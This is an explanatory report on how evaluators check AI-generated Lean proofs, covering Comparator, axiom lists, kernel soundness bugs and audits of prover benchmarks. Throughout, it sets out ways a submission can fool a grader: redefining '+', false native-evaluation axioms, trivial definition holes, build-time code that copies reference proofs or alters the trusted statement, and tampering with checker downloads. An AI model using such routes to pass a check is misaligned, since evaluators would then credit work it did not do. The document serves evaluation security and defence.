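| Kernel check | Compares the proof with the statement | Turn the check off with a debugging option, or add a theorem by a route that skips it |
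| Storage | Writes the .olean file | Write a malformed file that attacks the program that opens it |

An author can also cheat without breaking any rule of logic. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line makes "+" on natural numbers mean multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0 and proves it by computing both sides. After elaboration the statement is 1 × 0 = 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts it. But Lean still displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

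### Lean's four checks

Lean's reference manual sets out four checks in order of strictness, each of which adds to the protection of the ones before it.

| Fault in the submission | First check that catches it |
|---|---|
| "sorry" in the theorem's own proof | Check marks in the editor |
| "sorry" in a lemma that the proof uses | List of axioms |
| The target claim declared as an axiom | List of axioms |
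| A theorem added without a kernel check | Replay of the stored file |
| "+" redefined as multiplication | Comparator |
| Code that tampers with Lean or with the stored file | Comparator |
| A wrong statement in the grader's own file | None |

Two blue check marks appear beside a theorem in the editor when Lean has elaborated the statement and the kernel has accepted its proof. Building the file from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Either way, Lean takes the imported theorems and axioms as given. If a proof uses a lemma that ends in "sorry", the lemma gets a warning, but the theorem still gets the check marks.

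An incomplete proof is easy to miss in a large project. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that compares research papers with their accompanying Lean code, and warns that a repository can compile even when its central theorem depends indirectly on "sorry". LeanTrail therefore reports separately whether a proof is complete and whether its statement matches the paper's.

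The second check is the command that lists a theorem's axioms. It follows every lemma the proof uses, and every lemma those use, so it reveals unfinished steps at any depth. Searching the source text for "sorry", the placeholder for an unfinished step, is a poor substitute because the word may be in another file. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes running the command on every proof that compiled, from three AI provers on four benchmarks, whether or not the source looked suspicious. Two of the provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, had no proofs that relied on "sorry".

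An auditor has to know how to read the list.

| Name in the list | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| propext | Two statements that imply each other are equal |
| Quot.sound | Related objects are equal once they are grouped together |
| Classical.choice | A type known to have an element supplies a particular one |
| sorryAx | Anything at all, so that Lean can carry on past an unfinished proof |
| Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler | Compiled code gave the right answer (Lean 4.28 and earlier) |
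| A generated name containing "_native" | One particular compiled calculation gave the right answer (Lean 4.29 and later) |
| Any other name | Whatever its author declared |

The first three are the standard axioms. The chapter *Axioms and Computation* in the textbook Theorem Proving in Lean 4 explains that together they imply that every statement is either true or false. Mathematicians use that principle constantly, so an evaluation that banned the standard axioms would rule out most ordinary proofs. Any other declared axiom needs justification, because Lean does not check whether an axiom is true. For example, the chapter *Axioms* in the Lean manual declares a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it.

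The command that prints the list runs inside the same Lean session as the submission. Niels Voss pointed out in the discussion Rute opened that a submission can change how the command behaves. The list is therefore good evidence against careless mistakes but weak evidence against deliberate cheating.

The third check replays the stored file with lean4checker, a tool that reads the declarations in an .olean file and passes them through the kernel again. This exposes any theorem that a program added without a kernel check. Every Lean release since 4.28.0 includes the tool under the name leanchecker, according to the *Deprecated* notice for the older version on Reservoir, Lean's package index. By default the tool assumes that imported files are sound, but a "fresh" mode rechecks them too.

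Replay uses Lean's own kernel, so it can't catch a false proof that a kernel bug let through the first time. It also doesn't check that a file proves what the grader wanted proved. Rute's theorem passes replay, and so does a file that lacks the target theorem. A theorem went missing this way in 2025, when a prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek hit a bug in a common tactic that kept the theorem from reaching the kernel. Some Lean users suggested that replay would have prevented the problem, but Rute replied that it would not, because replay doesn't check that the theorem exists.

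He proposed an official tool to compare a submission with a trusted statement, and pointed to two unofficial tools that already did this. The Lean developers later built such a tool, Comparator, originally for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Some graders still use less strict checks because they are faster. Axiom Math acknowledges in its documentation that its proof-checking service, *verify proof*, trusts the Lean environment, and it directs people with untrusted code to stricter tools.

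### How Comparator works

Comparator takes two files as input. The grader writes Challenge, which states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of a proof. The system under evaluation supplies Solution, which repeats the theorem with a complete proof.

Comparator reads its settings from a short configuration file. In the minimal example on Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the file names the trusted and untrusted modules and lists the theorems to check (here, only one) and the permitted axioms (the three standard ones). It also has a switch for a second kernel, an independent program called nanoda. The switch is off in the example, so an evaluator who wants to use nanoda has to turn it on.

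Comparator first builds Challenge in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a running program. The build can read the whole file system but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files. Then, also in a sandbox, a separate program called lean4export converts the resulting .olean file into a format that any checker can read. Comparator repeats both steps for Solution.

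The export step protects against malformed files. Lean loads an .olean file straight into memory and follows the addresses inside it without validating them, so a carefully crafted file could take control of the program that opens it. If that happens to the exporter, the sandbox contains the damage. The exporter's output is still only data, which Comparator checks outside the sandbox.

Next, Comparator checks that the theorem statement and every definition behind it, down to the core library, are identical in the two exports. Rute's trick fails here because "+" refers to addition in Challenge and to multiplication in Solution. A subtler version, which leaves the statement alone and changes a definition several levels down, also fails. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own kernels, warns that a kernel alone offers no protection against such changes. The altered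 definitions are logically sound, and the attack misleads the person who reads the result.

Comparator then collects the axioms the proof depends on and rejects the submission if any is not on the permitted list. Finally, it replays all of Solution through Lean's kernel and, if the switch is on, through nanoda. Acceptance means that Solution proves the statement in Challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and passes every kernel that was run.

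The comparison requires identical statements, so a valid proof fails if its statement is equivalent but not identical. Identical text can also fail, because it can elaborate to different terms in two files with different local settings. Rute foresaw these false rejects and considered a few acceptable as long as the tool never produced a false accept. A benchmark can avoid most of them by giving the AI system the exact text of Challenge to complete.

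The guarantee also depends on how the grader prepares the machine. The project's build files and everything that Challenge imports must be trustworthy, and Comparator must run under an account without administrator rights. Most importantly, the guarantee is lost if anyone has already compiled Solution on that machine, even just to see whether it works, because code that ran during that build could have rewritten Challenge.

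A submission can run code while it builds, and the sandbox lets that code read the disk, so it could find a reference proof and copy it. Comparator would accept the copy because the proof is valid, and the evaluation would credit the system with a proof it hadn't produced itself. Comparator allows Challenge to contain a real proof in place of "sorry", but an evaluator should not put one there or anywhere else the build can read.

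Some tasks require an answer as well as a proof. Comparator supports these through "definition holes", blanks that the submission fills in. For a task such as "give a number greater than 37 and prove that it is", the submission can define the number as 38. But a submission can exploit some blanks. To find out whether a conjecture is true, a grader might leave a statement A blank in Challenge and require a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when A does, expecting A to be "true" or "false". A submission can instead define A as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial because every statement is equivalent to itself. Reservoir's page on Comparator therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, on every task with a hole. A safer design offers two fixed statements, the conjecture and its negation, and accepts a proof of either.

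### Permitted axioms and banned words

Comparator checks a proof's axioms against a list of permitted ones. A grader could instead list what to reject, such as suspicious words in the source or known dangerous axioms, but that is riskier, as native evaluation shows.

Some proofs include long calculations, such as confirming that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. The kernel can do these itself, but slowly. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and accepts the answer as an axiom. The trusted base then includes the compiler, which is much larger than the kernel.

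A Lean proof that uses native evaluation depends on everything that affects what the compiled code does, and a dishonest author can exploit this. Lean lets authors attach a faster compiled version to a function but does not check that the two versions agree. An author could define a function that always returns "no" and attach a compiled version that always returns "yes". Native evaluation would then supply an axiom that the function returns "yes", while the kernel can prove from the definition that it returns "no". From that contradiction, the author can prove any statement.

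A grader might respond by banning the tactic native_decide by name, but this would miss other ways to invoke native evaluation. The standard tactic decide performs it when given a certain option, the tactic bv_decide uses it internally, and an author can call the underlying axiom, Lean.ofReduceBool, directly. *Linter for native_decide* (Rothgang, May 2025) proposed an automatic warning in Mathlib for uses of native_decide. Because native evaluation can be invoked without that tactic, Damiano Testa, another contributor, suggested watching for the axiom instead.

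Until March 27, 2026, a grader could detect native evaluation in Lean by banning two axioms, Lean.ofReduceBool and Lean.trustCompiler. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0* (2026) announces that each native computation now introduces its own axiom with an automatically generated name. In an example from Breitner's *Heads up* (2026), "bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5" replaces the two old names in the axiom list. A grader that banned only the old names would stop detecting native evaluation after the upgrade, and no error message would reveal the failure. A grader that permitted only the three standard axioms would need no change, since neither the old names nor the new ones are among them.

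The change helps auditors who are willing to trust some native computation. The old axioms covered every compiled calculation at once, whereas each new one states a single result that someone can inspect or recompute. But nobody can list the generated names in advance, and permitting any name that contains "_native" would be unsafe because an untrusted author could declare a false axiom with a matching name.

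An auditor should read the list of permitted axioms actually in use, because a wrong entry can let through a proof that should fail. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, found that the configuration for Mathlib's daily nanoda check included Lean.trustCompiler unnecessarily. The extra entry did no harm in that case, because Lean.trustCompiler by itself asserts only something trivially true, and a native proof would still fail without Lean.ofReduceBool, which was not on the list.

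A grader cannot settle every question by checking axioms. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns a prime larger than a given number. In the discussion of Rute's proposal, Voss described a submission that proves such a function exists without constructing one. It then uses a Lean keyword to supply a program that runs forever, which Lean accepts as having the required type. SafeVerify's developer banned that keyword and several others for programming tasks, and called part of this approach a hack. SafeVerify is one of the two earlier tools Rute had named. The bans compensate for a specification that does not require the program to finish.

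### Two evaluations on open problems

Evaluations on unsolved problems depend heavily on proof checking because the grader has no known answer to compare with. The research organization Epoch AI describes its checking for two such evaluations in unusual detail.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures from the list of Erdős problems, all open in August 2026. A model could submit a proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Each attempt used two containers (isolated environments on a computer) without network access. In the first, the model had full control of a Lean installation and could run any program. The second held an untouched copy of Lean, the trusted statement and Comparator. Only the text of the submission passed from the first to the second.

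Using separate containers meets the condition that nobody has compiled the submission on the checking machine. An AI agent compiles its work repeatedly while searching for a proof. If Comparator ran in the same container, any of those builds could have changed the statement or the copy of Mathlib it depends on. With separate containers, the agent can damage only its own copies, which Comparator does not use.

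Comparator handles the other attacks that Adamczewski and Bloom list, which include code that runs during compilation, a theorem that only resembles the conjecture, altered definitions, extra axioms, and ways around the kernel. They explain that a native proof fails because it introduces the axiom Lean.ofReduceBool. That name no longer appears under Lean 4.29, but the proof would still fail because they permit only the three standard axioms. They name Lean's kernel, Comparator and its sandbox as the parts that must still be trusted. They mention replay only through Lean's own kernel, so turning on nanoda would be an obvious way to strengthen the setup.

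Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the trusted statements from the FormalConjectures repository and produced the other 18 with an automatic translator. Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, reviewed each of those 18 for faithfulness to the original.

In the main run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled three of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. Astra's score counts only two, or 3%, because the third solution cost $405 and the limit was $300 per problem. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices at the time, so the evaluation measured its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. A proof checker cannot detect this kind of error, because it affects the score but not the proof.

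*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used an earlier arrangement for 492 conjectures about integer sequences. This arrangement had three containers, again without network access. The model worked in the first, a clean copy of Lean compiled its submission in the second, and SafeVerify checked the compiled file in the third.

SafeVerify is based on lean4checker and adds a comparison between the submission and a trusted file. It replays the submission through the kernel and requires each target theorem to be present with the right name and exactly the right statement. Definitions must also match, except where the trusted file leaves a blank, and only the three standard axioms may appear. SafeVerify does most of what Comparator does. One difference is that the third container receives an .olean file that malicious code in the second container could have crafted. Comparator avoids loading such files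 outside a sandbox.

Adamczewski later rechecked every submission by one of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, with Comparator.

| | Conjectures settled |
|---|---|
| Accepted by SafeVerify | 147 |
| Rejected by Comparator because the Lean statement had an unusual defect | −5 |
| Accepted by Comparator after SafeVerify had run out of resources | +2 |
| Accepted by Comparator | 144 |

The score fell slightly, from 29.9% to 29.3%, but seven verdicts changed. Two were proofs that had been falsely rejected and now counted as passes. SafeVerify had found nothing wrong with them but reached its limits before it finished checking, and a grader should report such cases separately from failed proofs. The other five were passes lost because the benchmark's tasks were defective. Excluding those five tasks would make the score 144 of 487, or 29.6%.

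The close agreement is some evidence that the comparison and axiom steps are correct, because the two tools implement them independently. It is weaker evidence for the kernel, because both tools rely on Lean's. It does not show whether the other statements mean what their proposers intended. Adamczewski used the dataset unchanged and expects some of its conjectures to be misformalized. He plans to use Comparator for future versions of the benchmark.

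### An audit of released proofs

Developers who report a score on a proof benchmark sometimes publish the proofs, and anyone can then check them. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) rechecked the published proofs of three well-known AI provers, using the version of Mathlib that each prover had used.

The auditors found 635 proofs of miniF2F problems from two of the provers, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. None relied on "sorry", and all passed when the auditors allowed the axioms that trust the compiler. When they allowed only the three standard axioms, every proof passed again except 11 from Kimina, the only ones that used native_decide.

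The failures show that the 11 results rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The theorems may still be true and the calculations correct. Whether these proofs should count depends on the rules of the evaluation. The Kimina proofs are all for problems in the test half of miniF2F, which has 244 problems. If each proof solves a different problem, excluding the 11 lowers the score from 80.7% to 76.2%. The stricter rule might lower the score by less than this, because a prover run under that rule from the start might have found other proofs for some of those problems.

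The files released as miniF2F proofs for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the benchmark's own statements, each with "sorry" where the proof should have been. The developers may well have had valid proofs, but an outsider cannot confirm the reported score from that release. Lean compiles such files with only a warning, so a check for errors alone would have passed them all.

### What remains on trust

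A proof accepted by Comparator and an external kernel still depends on some assumptions. Lean's manual lists the main ones, and Reservoir's page on Comparator adds conditions on the machine.

An external kernel reduces the risk of a kernel bug but does not remove it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that a user who runs several checkers has to trust only that no bug is shared by all of them. It also notes that an external checker uses its own compiler and its own code for arithmetic on large numbers, so errors in Lean's versions are less likely to recur there. But people who write a second kernel may repeat a mistake made in the first. For example, one recent bug let both Lean's kernel and nanoda accept the same bogus proof, according to release notes in the Lean Language Reference.

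| Assumption that remains | What an evaluator can do about it |
|---|---|
| Lean's logic, with the three standard axioms, is consistent | Nothing within the evaluation, since every Lean proof depends on it |
| No bug affects all the kernels in use | Turn on nanoda, add further external kernels for important results, and keep them up to date |
| Comparator matches statements and collects axioms correctly | Recheck a sample with a separate tool, such as SafeVerify |
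| The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware work | Use a separate container without network access and an account without special rights |
| The trusted file's imports and build settings are genuine, and no untrusted code has run beside them | Start each check from a clean copy, and never compile a submission there first |
| The trusted statement and its definitions mean what the task means | Check them by hand before any system attempts the task |

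## Errors in the checker and the software around it

Running several kernels protects an evaluation from a bad proof only if at least one kernel rejects it, and in July 2026 two kernels accepted the same bad proof. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. People usually demonstrate such a bug by proving "False", the statement that never holds, because every other statement follows from it. Errors also occur in the front end, which turns source text into something the kernel can read, in the compiled code used for native evaluation, and in the external checkers that evaluators run as a safeguard.

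### The Collatz "disproof"

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, concerns a rule for positive whole numbers: if the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. It holds that repeating the rule from any starting number eventually gives 1. Starting from 6, for example, the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's disproof contained no "sorry". Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

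Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what happened in a post-mortem on August 1, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it as Lean 4.32.2 the same day.

The bug concerned inductive types, which are data types defined by how their values are built. A list, for example, is either empty or an element followed by another list. Some inductive types are nested, such as a tree whose branching points each hold a list of smaller trees. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) traces the error to nested types with phantom parameters, which a type declares but its values never use. The kernel handles nesting by building an auxiliary type. That type omitted the phantom parameters, so the kernel never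 checked what an author had supplied for them. De Moura classes this as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

Ordinary source text could not trigger the bug, because the front end checks the same arguments and catches the bad one. An author had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel, which nobody does by accident but a malicious author could do. Comparator's default settings gave no protection, because the bad definition got through the export step and Comparator replayed it through the same faulty kernel.

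nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped. It had an unrelated bug, however, a missing check on a name in one kind of expression, and the Collatz file put exactly that kind of expression in the skipped place. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a corrected version was available about a week before Gopinathan's report. An evaluator who ran both checkers but had not updated nanoda for a week would have recorded a refutation of the Collatz conjecture.

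Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that the two bugs were found at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them. Either way, bug reports are public, so a checker that hasn't been updated with the fixes has a publicly documented bug.

### What the review found

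On July 22, the same month as the Collatz bug, the developers had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This bug did not affect Comparator, and according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

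After the Collatz case, the developers reviewed the kernel more broadly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated August 10, lists 12 kernel changes, including the two July fixes.

| Kind of change | Number | Effect on Comparator with Lean's kernel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness bug | 2 | Could accept a false theorem |
| Soundness bug | 3 | None |
| Possible soundness bug | 1 | None |
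| Correction with no known effect on soundness | 2 | None known |
| Additional internal checks | 4 | None known |

The two bugs in the top row are the Collatz bug and a mistake in recognizing which types count as statements. The difference between two and five shows how much Comparator's export step helps. Several of the other bugs depend on hostile code running alongside the kernel, but Comparator gives the kernel only exported data.

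Five weeks later there were three more bugs. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), dated September 14, credits Daniel Selsam of OpenAI with finding all three using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel. In one, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made the result of a check depend on which checks had come before. An OpenAI agent then built two exploits from the report of that bug. In the other, the kernel returned "no" for a check on a malformed expression when it should have rejected the expression outright.

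Selsam's third route to False was in Lean's runtime, where the Claude agent that tested lean-zip had found a memory overflow. A counter that tracks how many parts of a program are using an object could overflow, and an attacker could turn this into a proof of False on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The same release also requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because older versions contain bugs that can make Lean unsound in rare cases. GMP and the runtime are both in the trusted base, although neither is part of the kernel.

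An evaluator who accepted proofs before these releases can recheck them without rerunning the AI system. The evaluator only needs to keep the exported proofs, record which checker versions accepted them, and replay them after each soundness fix. A proof that relied on the repaired bug will then fail.

### Proofs that never reach the kernel

Even a perfect kernel cannot check a theorem that never reaches it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a bug of this kind in Lean's "apply?" tactic, which searches the library for a result that settles the current goal. Authors normally use it while writing a proof, then replace it with its suggestion. In the affected versions, it could fill the gap with a hidden "sorry". Lean would normally warn about the "sorry", but in some proofs a different error stopped processing before the theorem reached the kernel, and Lean showed no warning or error. The file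 seemed to compile cleanly even though it contained no theorem.

At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one for a problem in miniF2F and two for problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from an undergraduate mathematics competition. One of the PutnamBench problems concerns an n-by-n table in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows are perpendicular as vectors. The task is to show that if the table contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then ab ≤ n. The submitted proof unpacks the hypotheses, states that a and b are each at most n, and then uses "apply?" for ab ≤ n, the inequality it was supposed to prove.

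These proofs don't show that the model was trying to cheat, since a stuck prover might well call a search tactic. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.20.0* (2025) dates the first repaired version to June 2, 2025. The two PutnamBench proofs exploited the bug in Lean 4.9.0, and a benchmark that stays on an old version to keep results comparable also keeps that version's bugs.

Comparator's documentation suggests that it does address the "apply?" bug, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does not because the bug operated below the tactic layer. The bug was still above the kernel, though, and their appendix explains that Lean dropped the theorem before kernel checking. Comparator looks for the named theorem in the exported file, compares its statement with the trusted one, and examines the axioms behind its proof. If the theorem is missing, Comparator has nothing to compare, and if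 the theorem is present with a hidden "sorry", Comparator finds the axiom for unfinished proofs and rejects it.

Comparator should reject a submission that omits a listed theorem, because the steps described on its Reservoir page can't succeed without the theorem. However, a sentence earlier on the page, read literally, covers only listed theorems that are in the submission. An evaluator can check this in a minute by submitting a file with the target theorem deleted and confirming that Comparator rejects it.

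### Compiled code that disagrees with its definition

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's full Lean version of the proof is 13 million lines long. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a version short enough to fit in a screenshot, which showed Lean's check marks beside the proof.

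Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the supposed proof relies on native evaluation, which runs compiled code. The compiled version of Lean's function for extracting part of a string disagreed with the function's logical definition. For certain extreme inputs, the definition gave an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty, using ordinary evaluation, and that it was not, using native evaluation, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction.

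The company found the mismatch while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. The mismatch affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the related memory problem about three hours after the report, and a contributor removed the remaining disagreement five days after it.

Trail of Bits stresses that the bug was not in the kernel. The native calculation appears as an extra axiom, so a grader that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected this proof before anyone knew the bug existed.

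### Bugs in external checkers

The nanoda bug in the Collatz case is one example of an error in a checker. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 found others. It produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, a proof assistant whose logic resembles Lean's, and some in independent Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. The person who ran the search cautioned that he had been able to give the model better tips for Rocq, so the result does not rank the two systems.

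The failure to find soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel was also out of date within months. The Collatz bug had probably been there all along. It is also in lean4lean, another checker, because that program copies the official kernel's handling of inductive types. Carneiro, announcing *Lean4Lean* in October 2023, described it as a direct port of the C++ code. If the faulty part dates from the original port, the bug was almost three years old when Kumar found it. A failed search for soundness bugs is evidence about the model and prompts used, and it needs repeating when stronger models appear.

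Developers of Lean checkers can compare their programs on the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs each checker on the same exported files. Breitner, discussing the *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), counted five checkers there in late February, and by November there were dozens. The table shows how some of them handled the 150 files that a checker should reject, according to the site's pages *Checker "official"*, *Checker "nanoda"*, *Checker "kiota"*, *Checker "lean4lean"* and *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*.

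| Checker | Written in | Handled correctly | Wrong | Declined to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, 4.35.0 | C++ | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 148 | 0 | 2 |
| kiota | Rust | 147 | 0 | 3 |
| lean4lean | Lean | 143 | 7 | 0 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 116 | 1 | 33 |

The count for nanoda includes any crashes, because the site can't distinguish them from rejections. A wrong answer also doesn't always make it possible to prove False. In January nanoda failed a test because it accepted a theorem whose "statement" wasn't a statement, which Breitner considered a borderline case that nobody could use to prove False. Declining to give a verdict is safe, but an evaluator who relied on vow-lean-kernel would get no verdict on many proofs.

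The official kernel's perfect score is little evidence that it has no undiscovered bugs. Breitner treats each newly discovered bug as a missing test, so the collection consists largely of known mistakes. Even if the 150 files were a random sample of possible bad proofs, a checker that rejected all of them could still accept up to about 2% of bad proofs (at 95% confidence).

### What a second checker buys

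A bug in one kernel is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times notes, and simple arithmetic shows how much that is worth. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad proofs. The chance that both accept a given bad proof is

P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did).

If two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 bad proofs and their failures are independent, both will accept the same bad proof one time in a million. If the second checker instead accepts 5% of the bad proofs that the first one accepts, both will accept 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times as many. Real failure rates are unknown, and 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, but most of the benefit of a second checker depends on independence.

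The bugs of July and September give some idea of how independent the checkers are.

| Bug in Lean's kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Collatz) | Did not have the bug, but an old version accepted the file through another | Had the same bug |
| Comparisons that depended on earlier ones | Rejected both exploits | No result given |
| Missing rejection of a malformed expression | Accepted the bad proof | Believed not to have the bug |
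| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Unaffected | No result given, but it runs on the same runtime |

As one would expect, the port, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's Collatz bug, and the separate program, nanoda, did not. But the malformed expression fooled nanoda and, as far as anyone knows, not lean4lean. An up-to-date nanoda would have caught three of the four cases, and adding lean4lean would probably have caught the other, so there is some reason to run both, even though neither is fully independent.

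Counting the checkers on the Arena overstates how independent they are. *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, which probably inherits many of nanoda's mistakes. kiota's developer, by contrast, wrote it from scratch. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, and nobody knows how much a model's code repeats errors from the checkers in its training data. Breitner also points out that developers have little to use as a specification apart from the official kernel's behavior. A developer who reproduces an odd corner case may be reproducing a bug. All these programs read the same export format, so an error in the exporter could make them all give wrong results.

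A search can remove the protection of using two checkers altogether. Suppose the checkers' errors are independent and both accept a bad proof one time in a million. A system that produces a million bad proofs then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that both accept. If it submits only a proof that has passed both checkers, the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies to that proof. If the theorem is false, the submitted proof is certainly bad.

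A directed search is more efficient still. If each bug takes 1,000 attempts to find, someone who generates proofs blindly needs about a million attempts to get past two checkers. Studying the checkers separately and finding a bug in each takes about 2,000, plus the work of combining the bugs in one file. The Collatz file combined bugs in this way, whether or not anyone planned it.

How much this matters for an evaluation depends on what the AI system can run while it works. It normally has Lean's own kernel, since it needs feedback on its proofs. If the evaluator keeps the other checkers out of the system's container and never uses their verdicts as a training reward, the system can't select for proofs that pass them. This protection is only partial, because the checkers' source code and bug reports are public and may be in the training data. A checker released after the model finished training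 is harder to prepare for.

The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026 passed a broader check than the Collatz file. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to the proof, the last being whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Every kernel people tried accepted the proof, including nanoda, which took 28 minutes on 80 threads. By then the developers had fixed the July and September bugs.

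Lean's official advice has changed accordingly. The current reference manual recommends always running Comparator with its "paranoid" option, which uses several independently written kernels, when checking a possibly malicious proof. Five kernels now come with Lean: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean, and the newer con-leche and con-ron. An evaluator who copies an older configuration with the external checker turned off no longer follows this recommendation.

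Updating all of these also creates an opportunity for tampering. A commenter on Hacker News expects AI systems to tamper with the distribution of checkers more often than they find soundness bugs, since a modified checker will accept anything. An evaluator should therefore download updates on a machine that the system under test can't reach and confirm that the files match the published release.

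### How much belongs in the kernel

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the proof assistant Isabelle, saw the Collatz case as a design problem. He opens his July 2026 post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic, with the Collatz "refutation" and concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He objects that Lean's kernel has to handle too much, including inductive types and recursive functions, which other systems build from simpler parts outside the kernel.

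HOL Light is the usual example of a proof assistant with a small kernel, which is about 500 lines long, roughly a sixteenth of the size of Lean's. A theorem in HOL Light is a protected kind of data that only a few basic kernel functions can create. Code outside the kernel must call these kernel functions to construct recursive functions, so a mistake in that code makes the construction fail rather than produce a false theorem. HOL Light can also discard a proof once it has the theorem, whereas Lean stores the whole proof as an object. Paulson suspects that only designers of systems with proof objects feel the need to put so much in the kernel.

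The bugs are some evidence for his view. The Collatz bug came from nested inductive types, and at least four of the 12 changes in Lean 4.33.0 concern inductive types. One of the September bugs also corrupted the rules that the kernel generates for an inductive type. A kernel without built-in inductive types couldn't have had these bugs.

Commenters on Hacker News said Lean is designed this way because many Lean and Rocq users want to run the programs they verify. These kernels can evaluate recursive functions directly, whereas HOL Light has to justify a calculation through many small logical steps. It matters how much of this work the kernel does, because only an error inside the kernel can produce a false theorem, although, as one commenter objected, some program has to do the logic in any system.

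De Moura responds to the Collatz case by calling for more kernels. He argues that independent checking still worked, because the file could pass only by exploiting two distinct bugs in two programs, and a current version of nanoda rejects it. This safeguard depends on storing proofs, which Paulson criticizes. Another program can recheck a Lean proof years later because Lean stored it, while a system that discards its proofs has to rerun the original construction.

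The disagreement is about whether a flaw in one small kernel is more likely than a set of flaws that lets a single file pass several large ones. Several large kernels look very strong against accidental mistakes, but their advantage is smaller against a search with access to all of them, and every additional feature is another possible source of flaws for the search to exploit. The two approaches are compatible, though, since a smaller kernel would also be easier to reimplement independently.

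con-leche and con-ron offer another way to make a large kernel trustworthy. Lean's manual describes both as verified, which means that their developers have proved properties of the code itself. Such a proof can rule out a forgotten check like the one behind the Collatz bug, provided that the specification covers it. It doesn't cover everything underneath. con-leche is written in Lean and therefore relies on Lean's runtime, while con-ron is written in Rust and does not.

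## Checking certificates from solvers and proofs about neural networks

Lean's kernel is small compared with the rest of Lean, but it has to check almost any mathematics that people can state. A program that checks only one kind of claim can be even simpler. A solver searches for answers to problems in a fixed format, such as logic formulas or systems of equations. Fast solvers are complicated, so proving a whole solver correct is rarely practical. Instead, the solver can output a certificate with each answer, which a short program can check.

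### An unsatisfiable formula, checked by hand

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. One variable might represent whether Ann comes to a meeting, and another whether Bob does. Each line of the formula is called a clause.

| Clause | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | At least one of them comes |
| 2 | a or not b | If Bob comes, so does Ann |
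| 3 | not a or b | If Ann comes, so does Bob |
| 4 | not a or not b | They do not both come |

If a formula has a solution, the solution serves as the certificate, because anyone can substitute the values and check them. These four clauses have no solution, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A reader can try all four combinations of two variables, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. A certificate of unsatisfiability therefore lists new clauses that follow from earlier ones and ends with the empty clause, which no combination of values can satisfy.

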